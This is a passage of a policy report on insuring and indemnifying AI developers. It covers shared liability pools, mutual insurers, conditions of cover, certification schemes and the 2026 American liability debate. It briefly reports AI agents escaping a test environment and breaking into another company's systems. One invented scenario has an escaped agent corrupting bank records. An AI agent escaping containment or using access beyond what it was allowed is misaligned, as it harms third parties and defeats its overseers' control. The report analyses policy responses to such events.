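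A fixed trigger would weaken the incentives of the richest developers most. Suppose the other developers had to pay for damages above $20 billion, and A caused a $200 billion accident. A would owe only $20 billion and keep $380 billion, while the other four would owe $180 billion, which would bankrupt D and E. If the trigger were instead half of what each developer can pay, A would cover the whole accident itself.

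To limit this moral hazard, Friedman suggests that the other developers could lend the money and the responsible developer would repay it over time. This would work for A, which could repay $180 billion. If D caused the same accident under the $20 billion trigger, it would have $20 billion left and owe $180 billion, so the loan would add little to its incentive to prevent accidents. Friedman also suggests restricting the responsible developer's access to government grants and legal safe harbours.

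An official body could make exceptions for companies whose survival mattered to the public, but any developer in trouble would claim to qualify. Exhaustion with very few exceptions therefore looks like the safest rule for incentives. It would delay compensation, because a bankruptcy court may need years to establish what a developer can pay, and the pool would have to advance money to victims in the meantime.

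### A government indemnity above the pool

Friedman presents shared liability as compatible with other policies. For example, if a developer could buy catastrophe insurance, the other developers would start paying only after that insurance ran out. A state could also add an indemnity above the pool, but it would first need to limit what each member owes. Without a limit, the pool would keep paying until every developer was bankrupt.

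With the 20% limit in the table, no blameless developer fails, and the state pays $308 billion of the $500 billion. But the limit also weakens monitoring. A would now lose $80 billion from D's accident, so it would pay for only $0.47 billion of safety work at D each year. Once damages passed $192 billion, neither D nor its rivals would lose anything more. The state could partly correct this by making the other members pay a tenth of the damage above that point as co-insurance, about $31 billion in this case.

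Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, instead proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federally backed reinsurance for rare disasters. Developers would then share losses that many of them could afford alone, and would have much less reason to worry about a rival causing a catastrophe.

### The mutual insurer

Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that courts are slow and ill-equipped to manage AI risk, and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. The mutual they propose would enforce safety standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool money for safety research. Its members would own it, so they would pay for any failure to do this well.

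All three authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that it was co-founded by Kvist, who had worked at Anthropic, and Dattani, who had worked at the AI testing organisation METR. VentureBeat lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the company's investors. The authors therefore have ties to the insurance business and to Anthropic, a developer that the mutual would have to discipline.

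In a 2025 review, Trout recommends one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He does not expect developers to form it voluntarily, so he wants the law to require the insurance. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with its own captive insurer.

Members of a mutual can vote for its board, which would give developers some say over how their rivals behave. Trout thinks this could help with the "unilateralist's curse", in which one mistaken optimist is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each of five well-meaning developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent and each can release the model alone, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. If three of them had to approve a release, the chance would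 fall to about 0.9%. The real improvement would be smaller, because developers read the same research and may share blind spots.

The mutual could enforce its standards by charging careless members more, inspecting them or refusing to insure them. Refusal would be a weak threat if developers could operate without insurance, but if the law required insurance and only the mutual sold it, refusal would have much the same effect as withdrawing a licence.

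Incident review could be useful even before a catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, an opinion piece, criticizes the audits and federal assessments proposed afterwards for not addressing how developers build such test environments. Engineers from other developers could examine this and warn the rest of the industry, if OpenAI let them see what had happened.

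Pooling research would make developers less tempted to wait for a rival's discovery. Suppose a $100 million project would save each of five developers $30 million in expected losses. None would pay for it alone, but a mutual covering all five would save $150 million. Trout expects such an insurer to support work on controlling untrustworthy AI agents and testing for dangerous capabilities. He does not expect it to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its members' existing products.

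In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, as a precedent for insurers that prevent losses. It encouraged owners to build in brick, spread methods of preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment. But fires were common enough for it to learn which houses burned, while an AI mutual would have only a handful of members and might have no catastrophes to study.

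Building up reserves would also take a long time. If five developers each paid $1 billion a year, they would have $50 billion after a decade without claims, a tenth of the cost of a $500 billion catastrophe. Trout and colleagues therefore treat a developers' mutual as only one of several possible ways to cover such losses.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The nuclear power industry is the best-known case of companies policing one another's safety. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt every reactor owner in the United States. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at all plants.

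INPO inspects plants, collects good practices and rates each plant on a scale from 1, the best, to 5. It relies mainly on peer pressure, since few chief executives want their counterparts at other companies to see a poor rating. A poor inspection can also raise an operator's insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the operators' mutual insurer, uses INPO's inspections in setting them. NEIL covers only INPO members.

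Peer pressure was not always enough. Trout cites a case from the scholar Joseph Rees in which INPO passed damaging information about a plant's owner to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the owner's two most senior executives lost their jobs. The Commission can revoke a plant's licence, and Rees and Neil Gunningham argue that the threat of tougher public regulation helps keep self-regulation working. An AI mutual without a strong regulator behind it would lack this support.

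Trout, relying on Rees, Gunningham and John Gudgel, calls INPO an unusually effective example of self-regulation that substantially raised safety across the industry. These sources are largely histories and case studies. No similar group of American reactors operated without INPO after the accident, and federal regulation became stricter at the same time, so it is hard to separate INPO's effect on safety from that of regulation.

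The evidence that shared *liability* caused this monitoring is weaker. Reddy, in a commentary on AI insurance, argues that INPO emerged partly because operators knew that another company's negligence could cost them a retrospective premium. But Congress introduced those premiums in 1975, and operators created INPO only after the accident four years later. Trout concludes that a debt payable only after a disaster may not be enough to make rivals cooperate. This is a weak test of Friedman's idea, though, because operators then risked at most $5 million per reactor, and a developer that could owe $204 billion would probably watch its rivals more closely.

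Trout also takes the accident as a sign that mutuals work better than insurers with outside shareholders, since American Nuclear Insurers already covered the operators' liability when it happened in 1979. The comparison is not quite fair, because NEIL began after the accident had frightened the industry. NEIL also mainly insures its members' own plants and income, which they have strong reason to protect, whereas an AI mutual would mainly cover harm to other people.

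Shared exposure can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. The two sides abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Friedman's scheme could strengthen this motive. In the $500 billion example, A and B would together save $350 billion if D defeated the victims' lawsuit, so they might spend heavily on D's lawyers.

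### Opening models to rivals

Most American utilities were regional monopolies in 1979, so a utility in Ohio could show its control room to one from Georgia without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and an engineer visiting a rival could learn how it trains its models. Their staff also move easily between companies, which makes secrets harder to protect.

The mutual could employ its own inspectors and share only the inspectors' conclusions with members. Developers have shown some willingness to accept outsiders. AI Central reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Their role resembles that of an insurer's inspector, though accepting them is very different from admitting a competitor.

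Confidentiality would make developers more willing to cooperate, but it would keep the public from checking the results. INPO does not publish its plant ratings, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold reports that INPO had voluntarily given it. An AI mutual could keep its reports from the public while sharing serious findings with a regulator, though members might then tell the mutual's inspectors less.

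Inspectors would also find it harder to know what to inspect. Live Science notes that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are easier to hide than a nuclear plant. A developer could show the mutual one model and keep a more dangerous one for internal use.

### Antitrust and small developers

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. American courts judge many of these agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. Friedman thinks genuine agreements on safety practices and audits would probably survive this test, but suggests that Congress write an exemption into the law to remove any doubt. Trout expects an insurance mandate to give similar protection.

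An antitrust exemption would give developers legal protection they may otherwise lack. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. Sharing the results of a safety test is probably lawful without new legislation. An agreement among the five largest developers to delay their next models would be much riskier legally, since it would limit what customers could buy. Federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules where states regulate it, but the exemption excludes boycotts, so a mutual insurer that refused to cover a competitor of its members could still face a lawsuit.

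Shipowners' mutuals provide a lawful precedent for sharing very large claims. They cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and the main ones pool their biggest losses. The European Commission investigated their agreements in 2010 and closed the case two years later without finding a violation.

Large developers could nevertheless use a pool to keep small ones out of the market. After D's $200 billion accident, A pays about 16% of what it has, while E pays 94%. Investors would hesitate to fund a start-up that a rival's mistake could ruin. AI Central similarly objects to compulsory audits because they require lawyers and compliance staff that the largest companies can most easily afford. Exempting small developers would protect competition, but an exempt company could cause a catastrophe with no pool to pay for it.

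Voting rules create another risk, because if votes in the mutual were allocated by risk score, A and B would control 60% of them and could set standards that suited their own products. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), steel producers had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic electrical conduit out of its code, and the Supreme Court held that antitrust law could apply to this conduct. Independent directors, published standards and a right of appeal to a regulator would make such abuses harder.

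### Careful and careless members

Friedman relies on risk scores to stop careful developers from subsidising careless ones, but the scores are based on compute, parameters and revenue, which mostly measure a company's size. If C doubled its spending on safeguards, its score would still be 20. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which Friedman cites as a model, also uses examiners' ratings of each bank, and a fair AI formula would need something comparable.

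Suppose D has a 1% chance each year of causing the $200 billion accident. D's risk then costs C an average of about $376 million a year, however careful C is. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would save C about $340 million a year, so C might offer to pay D to do it. The public would be safer, but D would have profited from its own carelessness. Friedman regards the careful developers' resentment as useful because it would lead them to put pressure on D, but they would need some way to do so, such as the power to raise D's premium in a mutual.

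### One event that ruins everyone

The five developers can pay the $500 billion in the example only if they keep their value after the accident. If the accident halved what each could pay, together they could raise only $400 billion. All five would go bankrupt, and the victims would still be $100 billion short.

Guaranty associations face less of this danger because they can draw on many insurers, and state laws usually limit what they can charge each one in a year. There are few AI developers, and one attacker could exploit a weakness that several of their models share. Adding members would help only if the new members did not lose their value in the same crisis.

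Unlimited shared liability could therefore make a bailout more likely. A government might let D fail, but it would find it much harder to let every leading developer fail at once, especially if the armed forces and hospitals depended on their models. Developers that expected a rescue would have less reason to monitor one another. Capping what each member owes, with a government indemnity priced in advance for losses above the cap, would make a rescue less likely, but the public would bear most of a very large loss.

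## Conditions of cover: what is insured, who decides and what forfeits it

Cost sharing lets a developer choose its own precautions and makes it pay part of the loss if they fail. A state can also make an indemnity conditional on the developer testing its models, protecting them from theft and reporting accidents. Cost sharing suits precautions that the developer understands better than officials do, as long as it can pay its share. Conditions are more useful when experts agree on a precaution and inspectors can check it, or when the loss would bankrupt the developer whatever its share.

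Conditions can also restore some of the care that an indemnity discourages. In the earlier invented example, a developer worth $100 billion spent only $0.17 billion a year on safety under a free indemnity with 10% co-insurance. Suppose it keeps the indemnity only if it spends a required amount on effective safety measures. Losing the cover would raise its owners' loss in a $500 billion catastrophe from $59 billion to $100 billion, so they would spend up to about $1.40 billion a year to keep it. Spending that much would cut the yearly risk from 1.69% to 0.49%. But if the state required the ideal $2.30 billion, the owners would do better to give up the cover and spend $0.69 billion. To get them to spend more than about $1.40 billion, the state would have to make the cover compulsory or fine them before any accident.

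### The covered event

CSIS wants Congress to define the covered event in advance as "foundation model failure", meaning the failure of a general model on which other companies build products. That definition might not cover misuse. If a criminal gets a model to write working malware, the model has arguably not failed, because it did what its user asked. A safer definition would cover harm to third parties to which a developer's model materially contributed, whether through error, misuse or the model's own unauthorised actions.

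The definition also has to keep out claims in which AI played no real part. The insurer W.R. Berkley has an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that under this wording, a plaintiff's lawyer could leave a company without cover simply by mentioning AI. If an indemnity were worded as loosely, a lawyer could draw on public money just by mentioning AI.

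The dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers shows how much an unclear clause can cost. On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya reached Merck through a Ukrainian accounting program. It infected about 10,000 of the company's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, disrupting manufacturing, research and sales. Merck had 26 property policies with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. They covered damage to data and software, but not loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible, and most of the insurers refused to pay.

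In *Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins. Co.* (2023), the insurers argued that "hostile" in the exclusion included any government act that showed ill will. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, rejected this and held that the exclusion required military action. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the policyholder's favour. The trial judge had also pointed out that the insurers knew about cyberattacks by states but had not changed the wording.

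Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023) reports that Merck had settled with many of its insurers by then, but eight were still disputing the claim. CSIS describes the case as a dispute over roughly $1.4 billion, though only about $699 million was at issue in the appeal. The case settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and the day before the state's supreme court was due to hear it. A family that had lost its income probably could not wait as long as a large drug company.

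An AI indemnity would face the same question if a foreign government stole a model and used it in an attack. Excluding such attacks would make compensation depend on proving who was responsible, perhaps with secret intelligence. The international nuclear conventions avoid part of this problem because, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, none of them excuses a reactor operator from liability for a terrorist attack.

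### The loss threshold and the official who certifies it

If the state pays nothing until damages pass a threshold higher than the deductible, a developer can owe less for a larger accident. Suppose the deductible is $10 billion, the co-insurance rate is 10%, and the threshold is $20 billion. A developer that caused $19.9 billion of damage would owe all of it, but if the damage were $20.1 billion, it would owe only $11.01 billion. The developer would therefore save almost $9 billion if the accident were slightly larger, or if the damage from the same accident were estimated slightly higher. Setting the threshold equal to the deductible removes this drop in liability.

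The contract must also say which losses count together. If one faulty model causes $20 million of damage at each of 1,000 hospitals, the total is $20 billion. If the contract treated these as 1,000 separate events, none would come near the deductible, and the state would pay nothing. Counting all losses from one cause as one event avoids this, although the parties could still dispute the cause.

Under the terrorism programme, the Treasury Secretary decides whether an event qualifies, and courts cannot review the decision. This prevents a lawsuit like Merck's over the certification, but it also means that no judge can resolve doubts against the party that wants to avoid paying, as happened in Merck's case. An official has reasons to refuse certification if it would commit $441 billion or amount to admitting that a favoured company had caused a disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided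 that the Three Mile Island accident, the worst in the history of American commercial reactors, was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the waiver of operators' defences did not apply.

A state could split certification between an independent technical panel and an official. The panel would determine whether a covered model contributed to the harm and estimate the losses. If both tests were met, certification would follow automatically after, say, 90 days, unless the official refused in writing. Victims could challenge a refusal in court. A provisional estimate would let payments begin before courts had settled every claim.

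### Duties before the event

The developer's duties would include testing, security, incident reports and access for inspectors. A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, so the contract could refer to a standard that experts revise. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company similarly makes its cover conditional on certification against its own AIUC-1 standard, with outside evaluations every quarter.

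Some changes in a developer's work should also reopen the terms of cover. Weil (2026) lists three in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*: a new frontier training run, the release of a model's weights, and capabilities beyond those already evaluated. Routine updates would stay covered by the existing policy. This is more practical than approving each version, because developers update their models often.

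A duty to report incidents is hard to enforce, because a developer that fears losing its cover has a reason to hide accidents. Illinois requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS recommends a voluntary system modelled on American aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year. They do so partly because officials remove identifying details and filing a report gives some protection from enforcement. An indemnity could similarly promise that developers would never lose cover for reporting an incident honestly, but could lose it for concealing one.

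Fines can enforce these duties before a catastrophe happens. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, released in June 2026, would fine the largest frontier developers up to $1 million a day for each violation. At the maximum rate, two violations lasting a year would cost $730 million, almost exactly what the developer in the example would save each year by giving up its cover instead of spending $2.30 billion on safety.

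### Forfeiture or recovery

If a reckless developer breaks a condition and a catastrophe follows, the state can cancel the cover, or it can pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer. The table compares these choices for the $500 billion catastrophe and the $100 billion developer, using the same deductible and co-insurance as before.

| | Developer loses | State's final cost | Victims receive |
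|---|---|---|---|
| No breach of conditions | $59 billion | $441 billion | $500 billion |
| Breach, and the state cancels cover | $100 billion | $0 | $100 billion |
| Breach, and the state pays and then recovers | $100 billion | $400 billion | $500 billion |

The developer loses everything after a breach under either forfeiture or recovery, so it has the same reason to comply. Recovery protects the victims far better because the state bears the risk that the developer cannot pay. Even if the developer could afford the whole $500 billion, the victims would get their money sooner. British law takes this approach to compulsory car insurance. An insurer generally has to pay an injured person even if the driver broke the policy's terms, and can then pursue the driver. The space-launch exclusion for wilful misconduct is closer to forfeiture.

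Forfeiture would also give the state a reason to search for a missed deadline after the disaster, because finding one would save it $441 billion. If the state instead had to pay victims and then recover the money from the developer, it could still search for a missed deadline, but victims wouldn't have to wait for the result. The state would also have a stronger reason to inspect the developer beforehand, since finding a breach would no longer release it from paying.

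Officials might quietly drop the recovery claim to save an important company. Recklessness would then cost the company's owners no more than an honest mistake. The law could require the state to pursue the claim, and could make executives personally liable for deceiving inspectors. It should also rank the state behind any unpaid victims if the developer goes bankrupt.

The government should recover its full payment from the indemnified party only if that party's serious misconduct contributed to the harm. If ordinary carelessness were enough, the indemnity would fail in many of the cases it was meant to cover. A late report that had no effect on the harm could instead lead to a fine or a higher fee.

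Paying first still requires the victim to have a valid claim. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, goes further and proposes state-backed compensation without proof of fault. Tran makes this proposal in the context of regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under official supervision with temporary legal exemptions. Public money is easier to justify there than for ordinary commercial products, because the state has agreed to the experiment.

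### Three invented events

Suppose an indemnity has a $10 billion deductible and 10% co-insurance, covers any harm that a developer's model materially contributed to, and pays victims first. In each event below, a court finds the developer liable and the developer can pay its share.

| Event | Damages | Developer pays at first | State pays at first | Who might repay the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
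| A criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down hospitals | $60 billion | $15 billion | $45 billion | The criminal |
| An autonomous agent escapes from a test and corrupts bank records | $30 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion | The developer, if it hid an earlier escape |
| A stranger modifies an open-weight model and attacks water systems | $40 billion | $13 billion | $27 billion | The stranger, and the developer if it skipped required tests |

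No safeguard stops every attempt, so the criminal's success does not prove that the developer broke a condition. Inspectors should check whether the developer ran the required tests and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. If it did, the state would bear most of the cost, because it is unlikely to recover $45 billion from the criminal.

The escaped agent might enter 300 banks over six weeks. The single-cause rule would make this one event, so the developer would pay one deductible. No person intended the attack, so a clause based on criminal or warlike intent would be hard to apply. The incident record would matter more, because if the developer had concealed a similar escape, the state would pay the banks' customers and other victims and then demand its $18 billion back from the developer.

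An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download and change it. Because the developer cannot monitor these copies, conditions of cover can control its conduct only until release. One useful condition would require the developer to test the model with the safeguards removed, because an attacker can remove them too. If someone else had added new training data and other software, the panel would have to decide how much the original model contributed to the harm. Excluding open-weight models from cover would save public money, but victims could then collect only what the developer could pay. Charging a higher fee before release would keep these models covered and make the developer consider the danger.

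### Protection earned through certification

Governments can also reward precautions by reducing what a developer owes. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) calls this the "carrot", where developers receive immunity in exchange for measures such as audits and disclosure. Haykel's "stick" is lawsuits, and the "net" is no-fault compensation.

The main American precedent is the SAFETY Act of 2002, which protects sellers of anti-terrorism products and services that the Department of Homeland Security has approved. Their liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance the Department requires them to carry. A higher level of approval gives the seller a defence that victims can normally overcome only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when applying for approval. The Act provides no public money for the losses that victims can no longer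 recover. It also covers products meant to reduce a danger that someone else creates, whereas an AI model may itself create the danger.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Participation would be voluntary. Certified developers would not be liable in tort when users misused their models, unless the developers' own conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

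Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks it would be similarly unworkable to hold AI developers responsible for everything people do with AI. The comparison is weaker for rare and extreme uses, because a developer may be able to make its model refuse to help design a biological weapon, while a telephone company can do little to stop a caller from lying.

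If a state combined Ball's protection with an indemnity, the hospital victims would get nothing from the developer or the state, because the indemnity pays only what the developer owes. The banks' customers would keep their claims, since Ball preserves liability when a developer's own model escapes from an internal system. The water-system victims would probably lose theirs, because a stranger misused the model. One of Ball's variations would solve this by limiting the protection to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, though he acknowledges that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit. A state that wanted to compensate victims of catastrophes would need such a limit.

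Several governments have begun to adopt licensed private verifiers, often called independent verification organisations. In the version that Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes, the government sets safety goals and the verifiers develop technical criteria for judging whether a company meets them. Their legal effect varies:

- **Connecticut** will license up to five verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027. Their findings will count as evidence in lawsuits.
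- **Ohio** has considered a bill that would presume a verified company not liable for the risks the verifier checked. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or of lying to the verifier or hiding a risk from it.
- **California** passed two laws in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that audits remain voluntary but can help reduce a company's liability. Weil had written in July that one of the bills, SB 813, had failed.

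Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and would look for lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities shopped among credit-rating agencies in the same way. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but recognising leniency takes expertise, and a main reason for using private verifiers is that the government lacks it. Weil prefers compulsory insurance, because an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose money.

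Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public licence. He adds that an insurer relying on a verifier would still risk its own money. The Connecticut and Ohio schemes also bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in, or working for, the companies they check. Fathom, which developed and promotes the verifier model, sponsored Allen's paper, and Ball was a Fathom fellow when he wrote his.

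Allen's safeguards would prevent some conflicts of interest, but a verifier's income would still depend on developers rehiring it. Under Ball's partial solution, all of a verifier's clients would lose their protection if it lost its licence, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax verifiers. But the penalty might be too severe to use. If one verifier had certified several leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits at once. It would be simpler for the state to assign the verifiers and pay them from the indemnity fee.

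Weil's alternative has a gap for catastrophes too large for an insurer to cover, which is where an indemnity matters most. He accepts that an insurer has no more at stake in these cases than a paid auditor. For those risks, he would require insurers to disclose their assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight. The state would therefore still need its own inspectors, even if insurers did most of the routine work.

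### Victims in other countries

An AI accident could harm people in dozens of countries, and the state that promised the indemnity might want to compensate only its own residents. Suppose $300 billion of the $500 billion loss falls on people abroad, and the indemnity excludes them. Even if they took the developer's entire $100 billion, they would recover only a third of their losses. They would also have to find a court with authority over the developer.

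*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. The local company may also be too small to pay.

The paper looks to nuclear treaties for a solution. Under the Paris Convention and a supplementary agreement, an accident is covered in three layers: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member states together. Claims go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. An AI accident may have no single location, so a treaty would need another rule, such as sending claims to the courts of the developer's home country. The amounts would also have to be much larger, since the three layers together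 would pay less than 1% of a $500 billion loss.

A global compensation fund could pay victims wherever they lived. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the international vaccine programme COVAX set up a scheme that compensated people for vaccine injuries without proof of fault, including in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* outlines a similar role for pooled compensation in AI but deliberately does not design an institution.

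The main obstacle is deciding who would pay. Countries with little or no nuclear industry questioned why they should help pay for accidents in larger and riskier programmes elsewhere, and countries without leading AI developers could make the same objection. A levy on developers would address this, but it would need the support of the United States and China, and the paper describes their rivalry as a serious barrier to any agreement. Mandatory national cover could also exclude poorer countries. The COVAX scheme avoided this by not requiring each country to have its own working insurance market.

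## Whether a state should indemnify AI developers at all

Every design for an indemnity assumes that the state should promise to pay. Many people in the American debate of 2026 wanted something other than an indemnity. The Trump administration opposed any protection from liability, campaigners wanted stricter liability, and OpenAI backed a bill to narrow developers' liability. Researchers who favour public money disagree about whether to commit it now or wait until more is known about AI accidents.

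### Leaving developers fully exposed

The simplest position is that a company that profits from a dangerous product should pay for all the harm it does, because it will then take more care. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model law from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, puts this view into a form that American states could adopt. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for any event, or any 12-month period, in which their model caused at least one of the following:

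- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries
- $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The law would apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Start-ups, universities and businesses that merely use a model would owe nothing under it. If several frontier developers had built on one another's work, a victim could collect the whole sum from any of them. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had altered the model.

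The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. It also objects to contracts that push the cost onto smaller companies, and its bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify a developer. The bill would not rule out a government indemnity, because a state offers one by choice. A companion bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would have states treat frontier models as products and their developers as the manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model.

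Another argument for liability is that it requires less political agreement than regulation. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that developers pay only if the disputed harm occurs, so someone who thinks AI catastrophes are unrealistic should expect the rule to cost very little. They also expect few unjustified lawsuits over extreme harm, because such events are rare and easy to recognise. They warn that insurance depends on liability, since a company that never expects to owe damages has no reason to buy cover.

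The administration reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of technology advisers, wants to avoid new regulation. On 13 September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, he told them in a post on X to slow down without waiting for permission. He wrote that they had a selfish reason to do so: "You face massive product-liability exposure if your products enable a truly damaging cyberattack." Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. Three days later he said that developers would be held liable if problems arose and that no new regulation was needed, according to Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*.

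Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He urged Congress not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability", which he said they were asking for. The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026) reports that he told CNBC six days later that a liability shield would be good business for the companies and bad business for the American people.

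Bessent was only partly right about what the companies wanted. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety with one another. Senator Josh Hawley described the request as an antitrust exemption, which would not have changed what a developer owes its victims. But that spring OpenAI had backed a state bill to limit liability.

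Full liability cannot make a developer pay more than it has. In the invented example used throughout this report, a developer worth $100 billion reduced the yearly risk of a $500 billion catastrophe only to 1%, but would have reduced it to 0.2% if it could have paid for all the damage. The institute's bill would make a victim's case easier to win, but the bill's summary lists no compulsory insurance to pay the award. The institute says that a single failure could cause more harm than any victim, business customer or insurer could absorb. That is a good reason to hold developers liable, but it also suggests that many victims would go unpaid.

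The administration's version is also weak because it relies on existing law that courts have barely applied to AI. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees that developers should be liable but objects to using their liability as an argument against regulation. He thinks liability works only with rules suited to AI. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that strict product-liability rules apply in Europe from 9 December 2026.

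### Limiting liability in return for safety duties

People who want to limit liability fear that lawsuits would stop a technology whose benefits are spread across society. Hyperdimensional's March 2025 essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that innovative industries in the United States have often grown where liability was limited. Its examples include COVID vaccines, SpaceX rockets, mobile phone towers and the internet. Software, which it calls the main driver of American growth for two decades, has also largely escaped tort claims.

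These examples mix different arrangements, and some, such as the one for launch companies, still require the industry to insure against part of the public's losses. The list also leaves out nuclear power, which had generous liability protection from 1957 but received no new reactor orders in the United States for about three decades after the late 1970s. Limited liability may help an industry grow, but cost and demand matter too.

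The clearest version of this bargain for AI is Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists three such harms: at least 100 people dead or seriously hurt, property damage of $1 billion or more, or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon developed with AI. The bill would cover models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing.

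OpenAI said that the approach in SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. It also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and the bill would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping national law. The bill does not appear to have become law.

The Illinois bill and the institute's model law treat almost the same events in opposite ways. Suppose a model causes $2 billion of property damage and the developer can pay.

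| Developer's conduct | Ordinary negligence law | Institute's strict-liability bill | SB 3444, with reports published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Owes nothing | Owes $2 billion | Owes nothing |
| Negligent | Owes $2 billion | Owes $2 billion | Owes nothing |
| Reckless | Owes $2 billion | Owes $2 billion | Owes $2 billion |

SB 3444 would therefore shift the loss from negligent developers to their victims. A negligent developer could owe $900 million for an accident that caused $900 million of damage, but nothing for one that caused $1.1 billion. Adding a government indemnity to this law would not help the victims of the larger accident, because an indemnity pays only what the developer owes.

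Weil and Arnold had criticised this kind of bargain a year earlier. They wrote that removing tort liability in return for measures as light as transparency and outside verification would be historically unusual and would greatly weaken developers' reasons to take any precaution the law did not expressly require. This objection applies strongly to SB 3444, whose main positive duty was to publish reports. A bargain that required costly, well-inspected safeguards would be easier to defend, although it would still leave some victims uncompensated.

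### OpenAI's blueprint and the bills in Congress

OpenAI has changed its position on liability protections. In March 2025, according to Insurance Journal, it proposed that the federal government offer liability protections, including relief from state rules on frontier models, to companies that voluntarily shared their models for review. In April 2026 it supported SB 3444. Its blueprint for a federal law, published that June, instead called for liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour.

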